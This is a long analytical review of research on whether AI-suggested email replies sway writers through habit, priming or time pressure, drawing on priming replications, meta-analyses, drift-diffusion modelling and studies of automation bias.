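Tapping "Thanks!" is automatic mainly in the sense that it is efficient. In *Do we really want AI answering on our behalf?*, fifty French-speaking students chose between suggested replies and writing their own in a range of professional and personal situations. They readily accepted suggestions for simple acknowledgements, which implies that they had a purpose and judged that a stock phrase would serve it. However, the scenarios were invented, and the students probably gave their choices more thought than they would on a train with a full inbox. Langer and colleagues had similarly argued that people become self-conscious in laboratories and may not show their habits there.

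Most of the unknowns concern suggested opinions, because accepting one may involve two things at once. The writer decides to use the sentence, and she may also come to believe it, or believe it more firmly. She can intend and control the decision without noticing the change in her belief. It is also unclear how much effort she makes. Reading a finished sentence is easier than composing one, but checking whether she believes it takes further effort, and the text looks the same if she skips that step.

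Accepting a suggestion without reading it comes closest to the everyday idea of an automatic act. Priming explains this case worst, since words the writer hasn't read can hardly influence what she thinks or how she phrases the next line. If she sends them unread, she has left some of the decision to the system, but through inattention rather than priming. She still has control after accepting the suggestion, because she can reread the draft and delete the words.

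In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) collected some evidence on how closely people check the suggestions they accept. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter in 15 minutes, with 5 more if needed. Pressing Tab brought up to five continuations, and the writer could insert one or keep typing. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

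In interviews, participants said they chose suggestions by style and by fit with the surrounding text. One accepted what "sounded like something I would write", and another looked at how well a suggestion connected to the sentence they had begun. Some took only a linking word, or used the suggestions for ideas without inserting any. These accounts suggest deliberate choice, but people can't report a choice they made without noticing, and someone who accepted a suggestion out of habit could honestly give the same reasons afterwards.

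The planted mistakes provide a check that doesn't rely on self-report. Most participants noticed that the suggestions contained errors, and some avoided the faulty ones or corrected them after inserting them. Judging by the records of what they accepted, others seem to have left some mistakes in, although nobody described doing so. People can know that a tool makes mistakes and still miss one. A writer who misses a spelling mistake may still have considered the content. Rismani and colleagues suggest that some people may have been paying attention to a suggestion's meaning and overlooked its grammar.

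Half of the participants had watched a video on how to use the tool, and the other half had watched a longer one that also explained how it works. Those who watched the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions per word written and produced letters with more errors. The explanation may have made them trust the tool too much. The finding on accepted suggestions needs to be replicated, because it comes from an exploratory analysis and a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite. If it is replicated, teaching writers how suggestions work will not be enough to make them check more carefully.

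This setting was poorly suited to detecting people who accept suggestions without reading them. Participants had to press a key to see any suggestions and then choose one from a list, so hardly anyone could have inserted a sentence by reflex. Accepting by reflex is easier when a suggestion appears inline without being requested and needs only one keypress.

### Habit or priming?

Habit can explain quick, repeated acceptance without priming. William James wrote in 1890 that activities people repeat often and in the same way need less and less conscious effort. He described a man whose wife sends him upstairs to dress for dinner. With his mind on his day at work, he takes off his clothes, puts on his nightclothes and goes to bed. He goes upstairs on purpose, but once his attention wanders, he follows his usual bedtime routine.

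One kind of habit that could matter for suggested replies is a habit of answering. People's own writing can be routine. One of Rismani's participants, for example, often began cover letters with "the same two sentences". The project manager thanks everyone who sends her minutes, and did so long before she had suggested replies. If the suggestion matches what she always writes, her reply is the same as it would have been without it, and the system has saved her some typing without taking over any decision.

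The other is a habit of tapping the first button before reading it. She might develop this habit after months in which the first button was nearly always fine. Her reply would then depend on whatever the system put there. If the first button was "Sure, I'll be there" and she had meant to decline, she would be in the position of James's husband.

Priming should look different from a habit of tapping. Priming depends on what the suggestion says, could happen the first time someone sees a menu, and could change the words of people who type their own reply. A habit would take many repetitions to form, would be strongest in a familiar inbox, would be fairly insensitive to what the button says, and would not affect typed replies.

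Habit explains the acceptance of stock acknowledgements better than priming does. The French students accepted suggestions most readily for messages that people answer in much the same way every time, and priming can change little in those replies. In Wenker's study, people who saw the AI menu sent more positive replies than people who saw the human-written one. He assigned the menus at random, so the two groups' habits should have been about the same and can't explain the difference, but a menu effect can, also without priming.

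There is less evidence that people accept suggestions out of habit. Wenker's participants accepted suggestions far more often for some emails than for others, which they would not have done if they had been tapping whatever appeared. But they answered twelve emails in a survey that shuffled the buttons, so they had little opportunity to form a tapping habit or fall back on an old one. Google's click figures show a preference for the first button, which is consistent with habitual tapping but also with people reading all three suggestions and liking the first one best.

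An experiment in people's own inboxes could separate these explanations. After several months of usually showing the accepting reply first, the software could start showing the refusal first. People who tap by position would sometimes choose the refusal by mistake and then have to correct it, and regular users should make this mistake more often than newcomers. People primed to say yes would look for the accepting reply wherever it was. If regular users made more of these mistakes, they would be losing control of some replies much as Wenker fears, but priming would not be the cause.

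## Which priming effects hold up, and which resemble reading a suggestion?

Psychologists use the word "priming" for several effects, some much better supported than others. One of the most dependable results in the field is that people recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". There is also solid evidence that people tend to reuse the form of a sentence they have just heard. The evidence that words about old age make people walk more slowly is much weaker. Wenker's theory depends on suggestions changing what people decide, and only this doubtful claim concerns people's actions rather than their reading or phrasing. But a suggested reply resembles the sentence experiments far more than the walking one. Those experiments give good reason to expect suggestions to change a writer's wording, some reason to expect a change of tone, and very little reason to expect a different decision.

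### Recognising related words

In a typical experiment on word-meaning priming, a person sees strings of letters on a screen and presses one key for a word and another for a non-word. People recognise "cat" slightly faster after "dog" than after "bus". The usual explanation is spreading activation. Memory links related words in a network, and reading "dog" partly activates its neighbours, which gives "cat" a head start. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) point out that this bias towards related words may be useful, since related things tend to occur close together.

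Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, ran by far the largest test across languages. A journal accepted their plan before they collected any data, so they could not adjust their hypotheses to fit the results. They analysed responses from 25,163 people in 19 languages. For each target word, they subtracted the average response time after a related word from the average after an unrelated one:

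priming for "cat" = time after "bus" − time after "dog"

The average difference was 31 milliseconds, or 0.12 standard deviations after adjusting for how fast and how variably each person responds. Every language showed the effect, with averages from 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations.

The effect fades quickly. Buchanan and colleagues compare their results with those of an earlier English-language database, the Semantic Priming Project. In that database, priming for the most strongly associated pairs was 0.21 standard deviations when the second word appeared 0.2 seconds after the first, and 0.16 when it appeared 1.2 seconds after, a drop of about a quarter. The project manager would usually take more than 1.2 seconds between reading a button and typing her first word, although the button may still be in view.

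The effect is also reliable only as an average across people. When the researchers compared two halves of each person's trials, the estimated reliability was 0.08. Someone who showed strong priming in one half was hardly more likely than anyone else to show it in the other, so a test like this could not identify writers who are easily swayed by suggestions.

*From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) cites other early experiments, from the 1950s and 1960s, in which people who had seen certain words became more likely to produce them later in the session. This kind of priming could lead the project manager to type "Sure" instead of "OK", whereas recognising a word 31 milliseconds sooner doesn't change what anyone writes.

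### Walking slowly after reading about old age

Behaviour priming is the claimed effect of incidental words or images on later, seemingly unrelated actions. Its best-known evidence comes from experiments that Bargh published with Mark Chen and Lara Burrows in 1996. In one, students rearranged scrambled words into sentences, and half received material that included words associated with old age, such as "grey". A researcher then secretly timed each student walking 9.75 metres along the corridor. Those who had seen the old-age words took about a second longer. When the researchers questioned 19 of the students afterwards, only one had noticed that the words might have had an influence.

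In another experiment, 34 students had to interrupt a conversation to ask for their next task. Students who had just unscrambled sentences about rudeness were more likely to interrupt than those whose sentences were polite or neutral. Bargh and his colleagues proposed that perceiving a word activates a concept, and that an active concept can trigger the matching behaviour without the person intending it. In the walking experiment, the words would activate the stereotype of old people, which would activate the idea of slowness and make the students walk more slowly. If this is right, a row of agreeable suggested replies might make the project manager more agreeable in general.

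Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking experiment with 120 students, twice as many as in the two original versions combined. They replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors and sealed the word task in envelopes so that the experimenters did not know which version each student had received. Students who had seen the old-age words were very slightly faster, taking 6.27 seconds compared with 6.39 for the others. A sample this size would probably have detected a one-second slowdown, but it had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the average in later reviews.

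In a second experiment, with 50 students, Doyen and colleagues told five experimenters to expect primed students to walk more slowly and five others to expect them to walk faster. They reinforced these expectations with an hour of briefing and a first "student" who was secretly an actor. This time the experimenters knew who had seen the old-age words, and they timed the walk by hand while the sensors also timed it.

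| Average walking time in seconds | Old-age words, sensors | Neutral words, sensors | Old-age words, stopwatch | Neutral words, stopwatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter expected slower walking | 6.95 | 6.52 | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Experimenter expected faster walking | 6.07 | 6.01 | 5.80 | 6.43 |

According to the sensors, the old-age words slowed students down only when the experimenter expected them to be slow. Experimenters who expected primed students to be fast also recorded a speed-up on their stopwatches that had not happened. This timing error cannot explain the 1996 result, because the person timing the students in that study did not know which words they had seen. But the experimenter who handed out the task could have known and treated the two groups differently.

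Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the expectation both contributed. Their data fit that conclusion, because expectation alone should also have made the other group faster, and the sensors detected no such effect. But with only ten experimenters and about a dozen students per condition, the conclusion is tentative. In both experiments, primed students choosing among four pictures of social groups picked the old person more often than chance would predict, so at least some of them had apparently taken in more about the words than they would have under the original account.

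### What hundreds of studies add up to

One way to settle such disagreements is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. The studies in this field measured everything from puzzle scores to donations, so researchers put them on a common scale:

d = (average of primed group − average of control group) / standard deviation

Weingarten and colleagues combined 352 effects from 133 studies that used words as primes and found an average *d* of about 0.33 to 0.35. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, added images and broader concepts such as money and religion, and found an average of 0.37 across 862 effects from 351 studies. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen primed person would show more of the predicted behaviour than a randomly chosen unprimed person about 60% of the time.

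If researchers ran many small experiments and published mainly the successes, these averages would be positive even if priming did nothing. Dai and colleagues tested for this bias in several ways and found some. The size of the remaining effect depends on which correction is used.

| How the average was estimated | *d* |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| Unpublished studies only | 0.26 |
| Correction for small studies, curved trend | 0.29 |
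| Correction for small studies, straight trend | 0.15 |
| Severe bias against all non-significant results | 0.27 |
| Severe bias against everything except significant positive results | 0.03 |
| Extreme bias, by a method that allows for related effects | 0.14 |
| Preregistered studies only | 0.02 |

The two corrections for small studies use the fact that small studies reported larger effects. The simpler one fits a straight line:

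expected *d* = 0.152 + 0.99 × standard error

A study with 32 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.25, so the line predicts a reported effect of 0.40. For an infinitely large study, which would have no standard error, it predicts 0.152. The 95% confidence interval is 0.025 to 0.279, which barely excludes zero.

Dai and colleagues consider the assumption behind the 0.03 too harsh, because their collection includes effects in both directions. This is reasonable, but a researcher who predicts slower walking has less reason to publish a significant result showing faster walking. The true bias could easily lie between the two assumptions.

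Field studies of goal priming test whether a subtle reminder of achievement, such as a photograph of a woman winning a race, improves people's work. In one fund-raising call centre, employees who saw the photograph raised almost 30% more money. A 2021 meta-analysis by Chen, Latham and colleagues put the average effect in field studies at 0.68. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, point out that a much larger meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.34 for openly setting people a goal. It would be strange if a subtle reminder worked twice as well.

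Shanks and Vadillo also found that the earlier analysis had left out field studies that met its own criteria and included one that did not. In their revised set of 13 effects from 683 people, they found suggestive evidence of publication bias and of samples too small to detect realistic effects. They concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated goal priming in the workplace. The effect may still exist, but the lack of evidence is relevant here because people use suggested replies in offices.

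### The defence of behaviour priming

Defenders of priming have evidence beyond a positive average effect. Dai and colleagues found an effect in both published and unpublished studies, and most of their corrections reduced it without removing it. Studies that excluded participants or adjusted for other variables, two common ways of making a result significant, did not report reliably larger effects than studies that didn't. The effect also appeared with many kinds of prime, including money, morality and achievement.

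They also argue that failed replications are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone repeating a study makes many choices, any of which might spoil the effect, and journal editors may now find a failure more interesting than a success. Weingarten and colleagues quote Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack, who argue that a replication has to recreate the original's psychological conditions, not only its materials. A word list that evoked old age for American students in the 1990s may not do so for Belgian students twenty years later. Doyen and colleagues had anticipated that problem, so they asked 80 people for adjectives they associated with old age and replaced words that did not carry over into French.

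The defenders' most interesting argument is that priming varies in ways that make sense. If a prime works by activating a goal, it should work better when people value that goal. Weingarten and colleagues found that it did, and that the average effect was close to zero when experimenters made the goal less attractive. Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern for primes linked to a specific behaviour, although few studies had lowered a goal's value. They also cite experiments in which exposure to a brand of iced tea made people drink more of it only if they were thirsty.

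On this account, a prime gives a person a small push towards something they already want, and someone with a good reason to resist will not follow it. This makes behaviour priming more believable, but less able to do what Wenker's theory requires.

### The case against it

In *Priming* (2026), a post on the blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack makes thirty objections, some of them overlapping, to the work of Dai and colleagues. His main objection is that a positive average across very different studies does not show that any particular experiment works. He complains that Dai and colleagues reported how precisely they knew the average, but not the range of effects to expect in a new study.

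Their figures allow a rough calculation. In their main analysis, the variance of the true effects was about 0.16 in total, which gives a standard deviation of 0.40. If true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them should fall within this range:

0.37 ± 1.96 × 0.40 = −0.41 to 1.15

On these assumptions, even with the uncorrected average, nearly one in five true effects would be negative, meaning that the prime pushed people away from the predicted behaviour. Nobody could predict from such a range whether cheerful buttons would make someone more or less agreeable.

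Schimmack also argues that most of the original experiments were too small. If the true effect is 0.37, a study with 30 people per group has only about a 29% chance of a significant result, and raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 115 people per group. A literature of small studies that nearly all succeed is therefore suspicious. Harris and colleagues raise a related doubt, which is that the reported effects of goal priming are larger than those of word-meaning priming, even though goal priming is a less direct process. Well-known goal-priming studies reported effects between 0.5 and 1, while word-meaning priming came to only about 0.06 on the same scale in one set of word-recognition data.

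Harris and colleagues also tried to repeat an experiment in which Bargh and others had found that words such as "win" and "succeed" helped people find more words in a puzzle. Their 98 participants found slightly fewer puzzle words after the achievement words, an average of 17.8 compared with 19.4, but the difference could be due to chance. Defenders of goal priming had reported that its effect grows stronger after a delay, so the team tested another 66 people with a five-minute delay and again found no effect.

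The preregistered studies, in which researchers recorded their plans in advance, are the hardest evidence for defenders to explain. Schimmack argues that their average effect of 0.02 rules out a simple claim of robustness. Dai and colleagues reply that this average rests on 13 effects, mostly from replications. Its confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.24, which excludes the headline figure of 0.37 but not the corrected figures of around 0.15. Experiments on money priming show the same contrast on a larger scale. Shanks and Vadillo report that 62% of studies without preregistration found a positive result, compared with 11% of preregistered ones.

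Schimmack's objection about awareness matters most for suggested replies. In 84% of the effects that Dai and colleagues collected, people could see the prime, and most of the studies did not question participants closely about what they had noticed. People may respond to a visible prime because they have guessed what the experimenter wants, or because it reminds them of something they care about. Some of these effects may well be real, but they would not establish the nonconscious influence that Wenker's argument depends on.

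### Reusing the form of a sentence

Language priming has no comparable crisis. In 1986 the psychologist Kathryn Bock had people repeat sentences and then describe unrelated pictures, in what they believed was a memory test. After repeating a passive sentence about a referee, for example, they were more likely to say that a church "is being struck by lightning" than that lightning was striking it. The sentence and the picture shared no subject matter, so people were reusing the grammatical form. Psychologists call this structural or syntactic priming.

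Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, combined 73 papers published from Bock's onwards. They measured the effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of using a form after hearing it with the odds otherwise. The average was 1.67 when the two sentences did not share a key word, and 3.26 when they did. If someone normally uses a form with probability *p*, an odds ratio of OR changes that probability to:

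p′ = OR × p / (1 − p + OR × p)

The project manager might write "I'll send the report to you" half the time and "I'll send you the report" the other half. The formula predicts that she will use the first form 63% of the time after reading a sentence in that form with a different verb, and 77% of the time if the sentence also contains "send". If she normally used the form only 10% of the time, the predictions would be 16% and 27%. The changes in phrasing are noticeable, but she promises to send the report either way.

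Mahowald and colleagues found no sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses to get significant results. But they estimated that studies of what strengthens or weakens structural priming had on average only a 53% chance of detecting the influence being tested, so claims about which people or situations produce more priming need caution. Children show structural priming too, as Kumarage, Donnelly and Kidd (2024) confirmed in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming experiments in children*, which covered 37 studies and 2,378 participants.

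Structural priming may be a by-product of learning. On this account, people constantly predict how a sentence will continue, and when it takes an unexpected form, they adjust their expectations slightly and become more likely to use that form themselves. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Syntactic Priming* describes evidence that the effect persists, builds up over repeated examples and depends on how surprising the form was, which fits this account. If so, a suggestion with an unusual structure should affect the next few sentences more than one with a familiar structure.

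The experiments also resemble the way people use writing tools. *HED LANG*, a paper about a labelling system for language experiments, describes a version in which people read a full sentence and then complete a partial one. Someone who reads an inline suggestion, rejects it and finishes the sentence herself does much the same thing.

### Matching a partner's words

People in conversation also pick up each other's words and sentence forms, a process psychologists call alignment. In 2004 Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that this happens largely through automatic priming, and that it helps speakers reach a shared understanding of what they are talking about.

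If Pickering and Garrod are right, the email primes the project manager's reply before any button appears. It asks "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", so her answer is likely to include "can" and "join". Suggestion software bases its options on the same email, so the buttons may repeat words she would have used anyway. To measure the effect of the suggestions, researchers have to keep the email the same and change only the options.

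Holly Branigan, Pickering and colleagues tested alignment with computers in 2011. In five experiments, participants took turns with a partner naming pictures and picking out the picture the partner had named. The researchers scripted the partner's answers, but told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was a computer. Participants tended to reuse the partner's names for things, such as calling a bench a "seat" after the partner had. They did so more when they believed the partner was a computer than when they believed it was a person, and more with a computer they believed to be basic than with one they believed to be advanced.

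This is good evidence that people will adopt a machine's words. But the difference between basic and advanced computers suggests that some of this was strategic, since it makes sense to stick to words that a limited partner is known to understand. A writer looking at a suggested reply has no such reason, because she is writing to a colleague who understands "OK" as well as "Sure". Only the automatic part of alignment should carry over to suggestions, so the effect may well be smaller than in the picture game.

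### Comparing the experiments with a suggested reply

| | Word-meaning priming | Behaviour priming | Language priming | Suggested reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prime relevant to the task? | Only as another word to read | Outwardly, no | Often, as an earlier turn or sentence | Yes, it answers the message |
| Do people notice it? | Usually | They usually see it, but supposedly not its influence | They notice the sentence, but rarely its form | Yes, though perhaps not its influence |
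| How long is the delay? | About a second or less | Often several minutes | Seconds, sometimes several sentences | None for a tap, seconds for typing |
| Can people copy it outright? | No | No | A word or a form | Yes, the whole reply |
| Does it carry information? | Hardly any | Supposedly none that matters | Some, about how a partner talks | Yes, about which answers are possible or usual |

On most of these points, a suggested reply is closest to language priming. It differs from all three kinds of experiment, however, because a writer can send the prime itself as the reply. So, as with Wenker's results, the clearest evidence of priming would come from what people type after reading suggestions they do not use.

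The effect of the information in a suggestion is also easy to mistake for priming. A menu can remind the project manager that she may decline, but she can also infer from it what other people expect. After reading three acceptances, she may think everyone is supposed to come. That could change her answer, but she would be drawing a conclusion, perhaps a poor one, that she could reconsider.

Researchers could separate the effect of learning what reply is expected from the effect of having just read the words by telling some participants, truthfully, that a computer had picked the suggested replies at random. Random suggestions contain no information about what is expected, so the first effect should mostly disappear and the second should remain.

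Priming may be weaker when people notice the suggestion. Dai and colleagues describe a theory, held by defenders of priming, that primes work best when people mistake the primed idea for their own thought. They also cite evidence that people who spot an attempt to influence them often push back. Suggested replies appear on labelled buttons, so their source is obvious. If the theory is right, they should be rather poor primes for behaviour, unless writers come to feel that the words are their own.

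### Wording, tone and decision

Language priming supports a firm prediction that people who read a suggestion and then type their own reply will reuse some of its words and sentence forms, even if they disagree with it. The project manager might reject "Sure, I'll be there" and type "Sure, I'll be there for the first half hour", which adds her own condition but keeps the suggested wording. Hancock and colleagues' claim that Gmail's options prime words and syntax is therefore well founded, although we cannot tell from the laboratory figures how large the effect would be in a real inbox.

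A prediction about tone is less secure. Part of a message's tone comes from particular words and punctuation, such as "happy to" or an exclamation mark, which writers can pick up like any other phrase. So typed replies should become somewhat warmer after warm suggestions. But none of the well-replicated experiments shows that friendly words put people in a friendlier frame of mind. The nearest evidence is Bargh's experiment with rude and polite words, which is part of the doubtful literature. If suggestions make replies warmer, researchers should check whether the extra warmth appears only in phrases taken from the suggestions or also in other phrases.

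Neither word-meaning priming nor structural priming gives us reason to expect people to decide differently. Reading "yes" may help someone recognise "agree" a few hundredths of a second sooner, and structural priming may affect how someone words a promise to send a report, but the promise is the same either way. Only behaviour priming would predict that agreeable words make people agree. Even if its defenders are right, the effect should be weakest when people have reasons of their own. A project manager with a clash in her calendar would probably decline whatever replies she was shown. One who doesn't mind either way might be easier to influence, but the decision would matter less to her, and researchers would need a large sample to detect the effect.

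The dependable research therefore supports the shift in sentiment that Wenker measured, but not the shift in decisions that he inferred from it.

### Why neither result settles the other

The failed walking experiments don't rule out an effect of suggested replies. The original claim was that reading a few scattered words would later change an unrelated action, without people knowing why. A suggested reply is a complete answer to the question in front of the writer, and she can send it with a tap. It could change what she sends by saving effort, reminding her of an option or giving her a phrase, even if reading words about old age doesn't make people walk more slowly.

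An experiment that finds people agree more often when the buttons are agreeable does not by itself demonstrate behaviour priming, because a menu effect can occur without priming, as in Wenker's experiment. To support behaviour priming, researchers would have to show people agreeable buttons under one email and then find that they accepted more requests in a later, unrelated email that had no buttons.

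## Do hurried people accept more suggestions?

Hurried people follow AI advice more in some experiments and less in others, and much depends on whether the advice arrives before or after they have their own answer. A suggested reply often arrives before, so hurry could well make people more likely to accept it. Yet in Wenker's experiment, people with only seconds to answer an email accepted fewer suggestions than people who could take their time.

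### How speed costs accuracy

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up, with random ups and downs, until it reaches one of two boundaries. Suppose the project manager has to accept or reject the suggested reply "Sure, I'll be there". She accepts it if the evidence climbs to the upper boundary *a* and rejects it if the evidence falls to 0.

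Her chance of accepting depends on three numbers. The drift rate *v* is the average speed and direction in which evidence builds up, positive for a suggestion that suits her and negative for one that doesn't. The boundary *a* reflects how much evidence she wants before she decides. The starting point *z* is her leaning before she has weighed any evidence, and if it is above half of *a*, she leans towards accepting. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) also lists non-decision time, which covers perceiving the options and moving the hand, and affects how long she takes but not what she chooses.

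If the random noise has a standard size of 1, the formula is:

P(accept) = (1 − exp(−2vz)) / (1 − exp(−2va))

Suppose she leans slightly towards tapping, so that *z* = 0.6*a*, and that hurry halves the evidence she needs, so that *a* falls from 2 to 1. For a poor suggestion with *v* = −1, the probability that she taps when unhurried is (1 − exp(2.4)) / (1 − exp(4)), or about 19%.

| Chance of accepting | Unhurried (*a* = 2) | Hurried (*a* = 1) |
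|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestion (*v* = −1) | 19% | 36% |
| Good suggestion (*v* = 1) | 93% | 81% |

Her average decision now takes less than a third as long, but she makes more mistakes of both kinds. Because the boundaries are so close together, a short run of noise can carry her across the wrong one, and she has less time to gather evidence that could correct her initial leaning. If she hurried still more, her acceptance rate for both suggestions would approach 60%, the rate her initial leaning alone would produce.

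With these numbers, hurry raises a writer's overall acceptance rate if more than about 40% of the suggestions are poor, and lowers it if fewer are.

An acceptance rate therefore combines two things that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates. Discrimination is how well a person tells correct advice from incorrect advice. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. By the usual formulas, the project manager's discrimination falls from 2.3 to 1.2 when she hurries, while her bias hardly changes (−0.28 and −0.26, where a negative number means a tendency to accept).

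The leaning of 0.6 is an assumption, but there is some evidence that advice can create a leaning. In the master's thesis *Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from an AI or a human adviser. In the drift-diffusion model fitted to their answers and response times, advice mainly shifted the starting point, and time pressure changed that shift. People with enough time leaned against an AI that was right only 60% of the time, and time pressure reduced this aversion. It did not make people rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time.

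The starting point doesn't always matter as much. *A race to belief* (2025) fitted the model to people's choices between AI and human informants in 30 situations. The starting point was 0.52, almost exactly halfway, for both factual and social questions, but the drift was towards the AI for factual questions and towards the human for social ones. If people treat email as social, they may not lean towards the software's suggestion.

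### Why Wenker's emails don't fit

The model can account for the overall drop in acceptance in Wenker's hurried group, because most of the suggestions suited their emails. But it predicts a drop for the suggestions that fitted well, and acceptance of those hardly fell. Acceptance fell mainly for three emails that needed details or answers the buttons didn't supply.

One possible reason is that people have typed their email replies for decades, so they may start closer to rejecting a suggestion, at perhaps *z* = 0.4*a*. Halving *a* would then reduce acceptance from 91% to about 74%, or from 70% to about 56%. Those figures are close to the results for two of Wenker's three difficult emails. But this habit should have affected the other nine emails too, and hurry made almost no difference to those.

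The effort of reading the options explains the pattern better. The project manager has to read three buttons before she knows that none of them fits, and hurried people tend to take in less. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* describes an experiment in which people could use up to four cues to make a judgement. The strategy that best described their choices used all four cues without time pressure, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure.

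If email is similar, a hurried writer reads one or two buttons. When the message is a thank-you note, the first button she reads will probably do, so she taps it. When somebody asks what time she will arrive, she knows from the question that she has to type a time and that reading the menu would only delay her, so she rejects the suggestions without evaluating them. The drift-diffusion model leaves out this kind of rejection because it assumes that she is already evaluating a suggestion.

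This is a guess about what Wenker's participants did, since he did not record where they looked. A study could test it by shortening the text on the buttons or showing one button instead of three. Either change should shrink the effect of hurry if the reason is the time it takes to read the buttons, but not if the reason is a habit of typing.

### What people do when they have to be quick

The idea that hurried people let software decide for them rests on a more general one, that people without time to think fall back on a default. Sharma and Seger (2026), in *Time Pressure Increases Reliance on Pavlovian Bias during Decision-Making*, found this in a simple laboratory task in which 98 people had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. Most people tend to act when they could gain something and hold back when they could lose something. With less time, participants relied more on this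 bias, even where it led to wrong choices.

The default in dealings with other people is much harder to establish. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published experiments in which four players each decided how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. People who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds. Rand and his colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them greedier. If they were right, a hurried employee might agree to a meeting because agreeing comes naturally, regardless of which replies were suggested.

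In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues reported a replication by 21 laboratories. With everyone included, people under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, which is practically no difference. But about 66% of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline, and 7.5% of the other group had answered too soon. When the researchers excluded all of these people, as the original study had done, the hurried group gave about 10 points more.

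The exclusions can produce such a gap even if hurry has no effect. Suppose a third of people are naturally quick and give 70% of their money, while everyone else is slower and gives 55%. The average is 60%. Nearly everybody can wait ten seconds, so the waiting group still averages 60%. Only the quick people meet the deadline, so the hurried group averages 70% once the others are excluded. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that this kind of selection, not time pressure, probably explained the difference.

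An experiment on suggested replies could easily have the same problem, because typing takes longer than tapping. Suppose that 80 out of 100 hurried people tap a suggestion, 20 type, and half of those who type miss the deadline. If the researchers discard late answers, the measured acceptance rate rises from 80% to 89% without any change in people's behaviour.

Fewer people miss a looser deadline, but it may not hurry them. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, 92% of the 104 people given a five-second limit in a cooperation game never exceeded it, but people with unlimited time typically took only 3.6 seconds to make the same decision. The countdown may have made people feel rushed, but most would probably have answered in time without it.

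Hurry may also affect how a person reads a suggestion. In 1993 Daniel Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone argued that people believe a statement as they take it in, and that rejecting it requires a second, more effortful step. They had people read crime reports in which statements printed in red were false, and then recommend a prison sentence. Readers who had to search for digits at the same time recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and about 6 when they made it sound milder. The false statements had much less effect on readers without the extra task. In another of their experiments, time pressure had a similar effect on how people judged a student.

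On this account, a rushed writer who reads "I think the new office layout will help us work together" might believe it at first and accept the suggestion before starting to doubt it. Later experiments narrowed the claim. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov found in 2005 that interrupting readers did not make them more likely to believe a statement if learning that it was false would be informative, as with learning that someone is not married. In 2009 Tobias Richter and colleagues found that people could reject false statements quickly, even while busy, if they knew enough about the subject.

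The project manager knows a lot about some of the things she is asked in the email. If she remembers that she is at the dentist tomorrow morning, she will immediately see that "Yes, I can" is wrong. She is more easily swayed by a suggestion when she would have to look up the answer, or when the suggestion expresses an opinion on something she hasn't thought about.

### Hurrying with an AI adviser

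Most experiments on hurry and AI use tasks with right answers, so researchers can see when people follow bad advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people under time pressure spent about 20 seconds on each task instead of 30. They were worse at adopting the AI's advice when it was right and at keeping their own answer when the AI was wrong. This matches the drift-diffusion example, although the researchers also think that stress made people rely more on the AI.

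In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed pairs of faces to 129 people for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, people said whether the two photographs showed the same person. They then saw the result from a simulated face-recognition system, which was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. They changed it in 17.7% of cases after viewing the faces for two seconds and in 14.8% after ten.

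This doesn't necessarily mean that hurry made them more trusting. Their own answers were worse after a two-second look, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to change their minds. Hurry also didn't significantly increase their acceptance of the system's mistakes. But the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, too few to rule out an increase, and accuracy fell somewhat more on those trials after the shorter viewings.

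People's confidence made more difference than the viewing time. When they had been guessing, they switched to the system's answer in 30% of cases where it was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had been definite, they switched in 6.7% of cases either way. How often they followed the system seems to have depended on how unsure they were, and hardly at all on whether its answer was right.

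Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 tissue experts, nearly all pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias whenever an expert first placed a sample on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for DNA tests, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 judgements each.

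When it did occur, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as greater severity, but they did not test the difference statistically. Each condition had only 19 cases, and these varied a great deal. By a rough calculation, the difference is about 1.35 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

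There is better evidence that hurry gave the AI more weight in general. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each final estimate had moved from the expert's own towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

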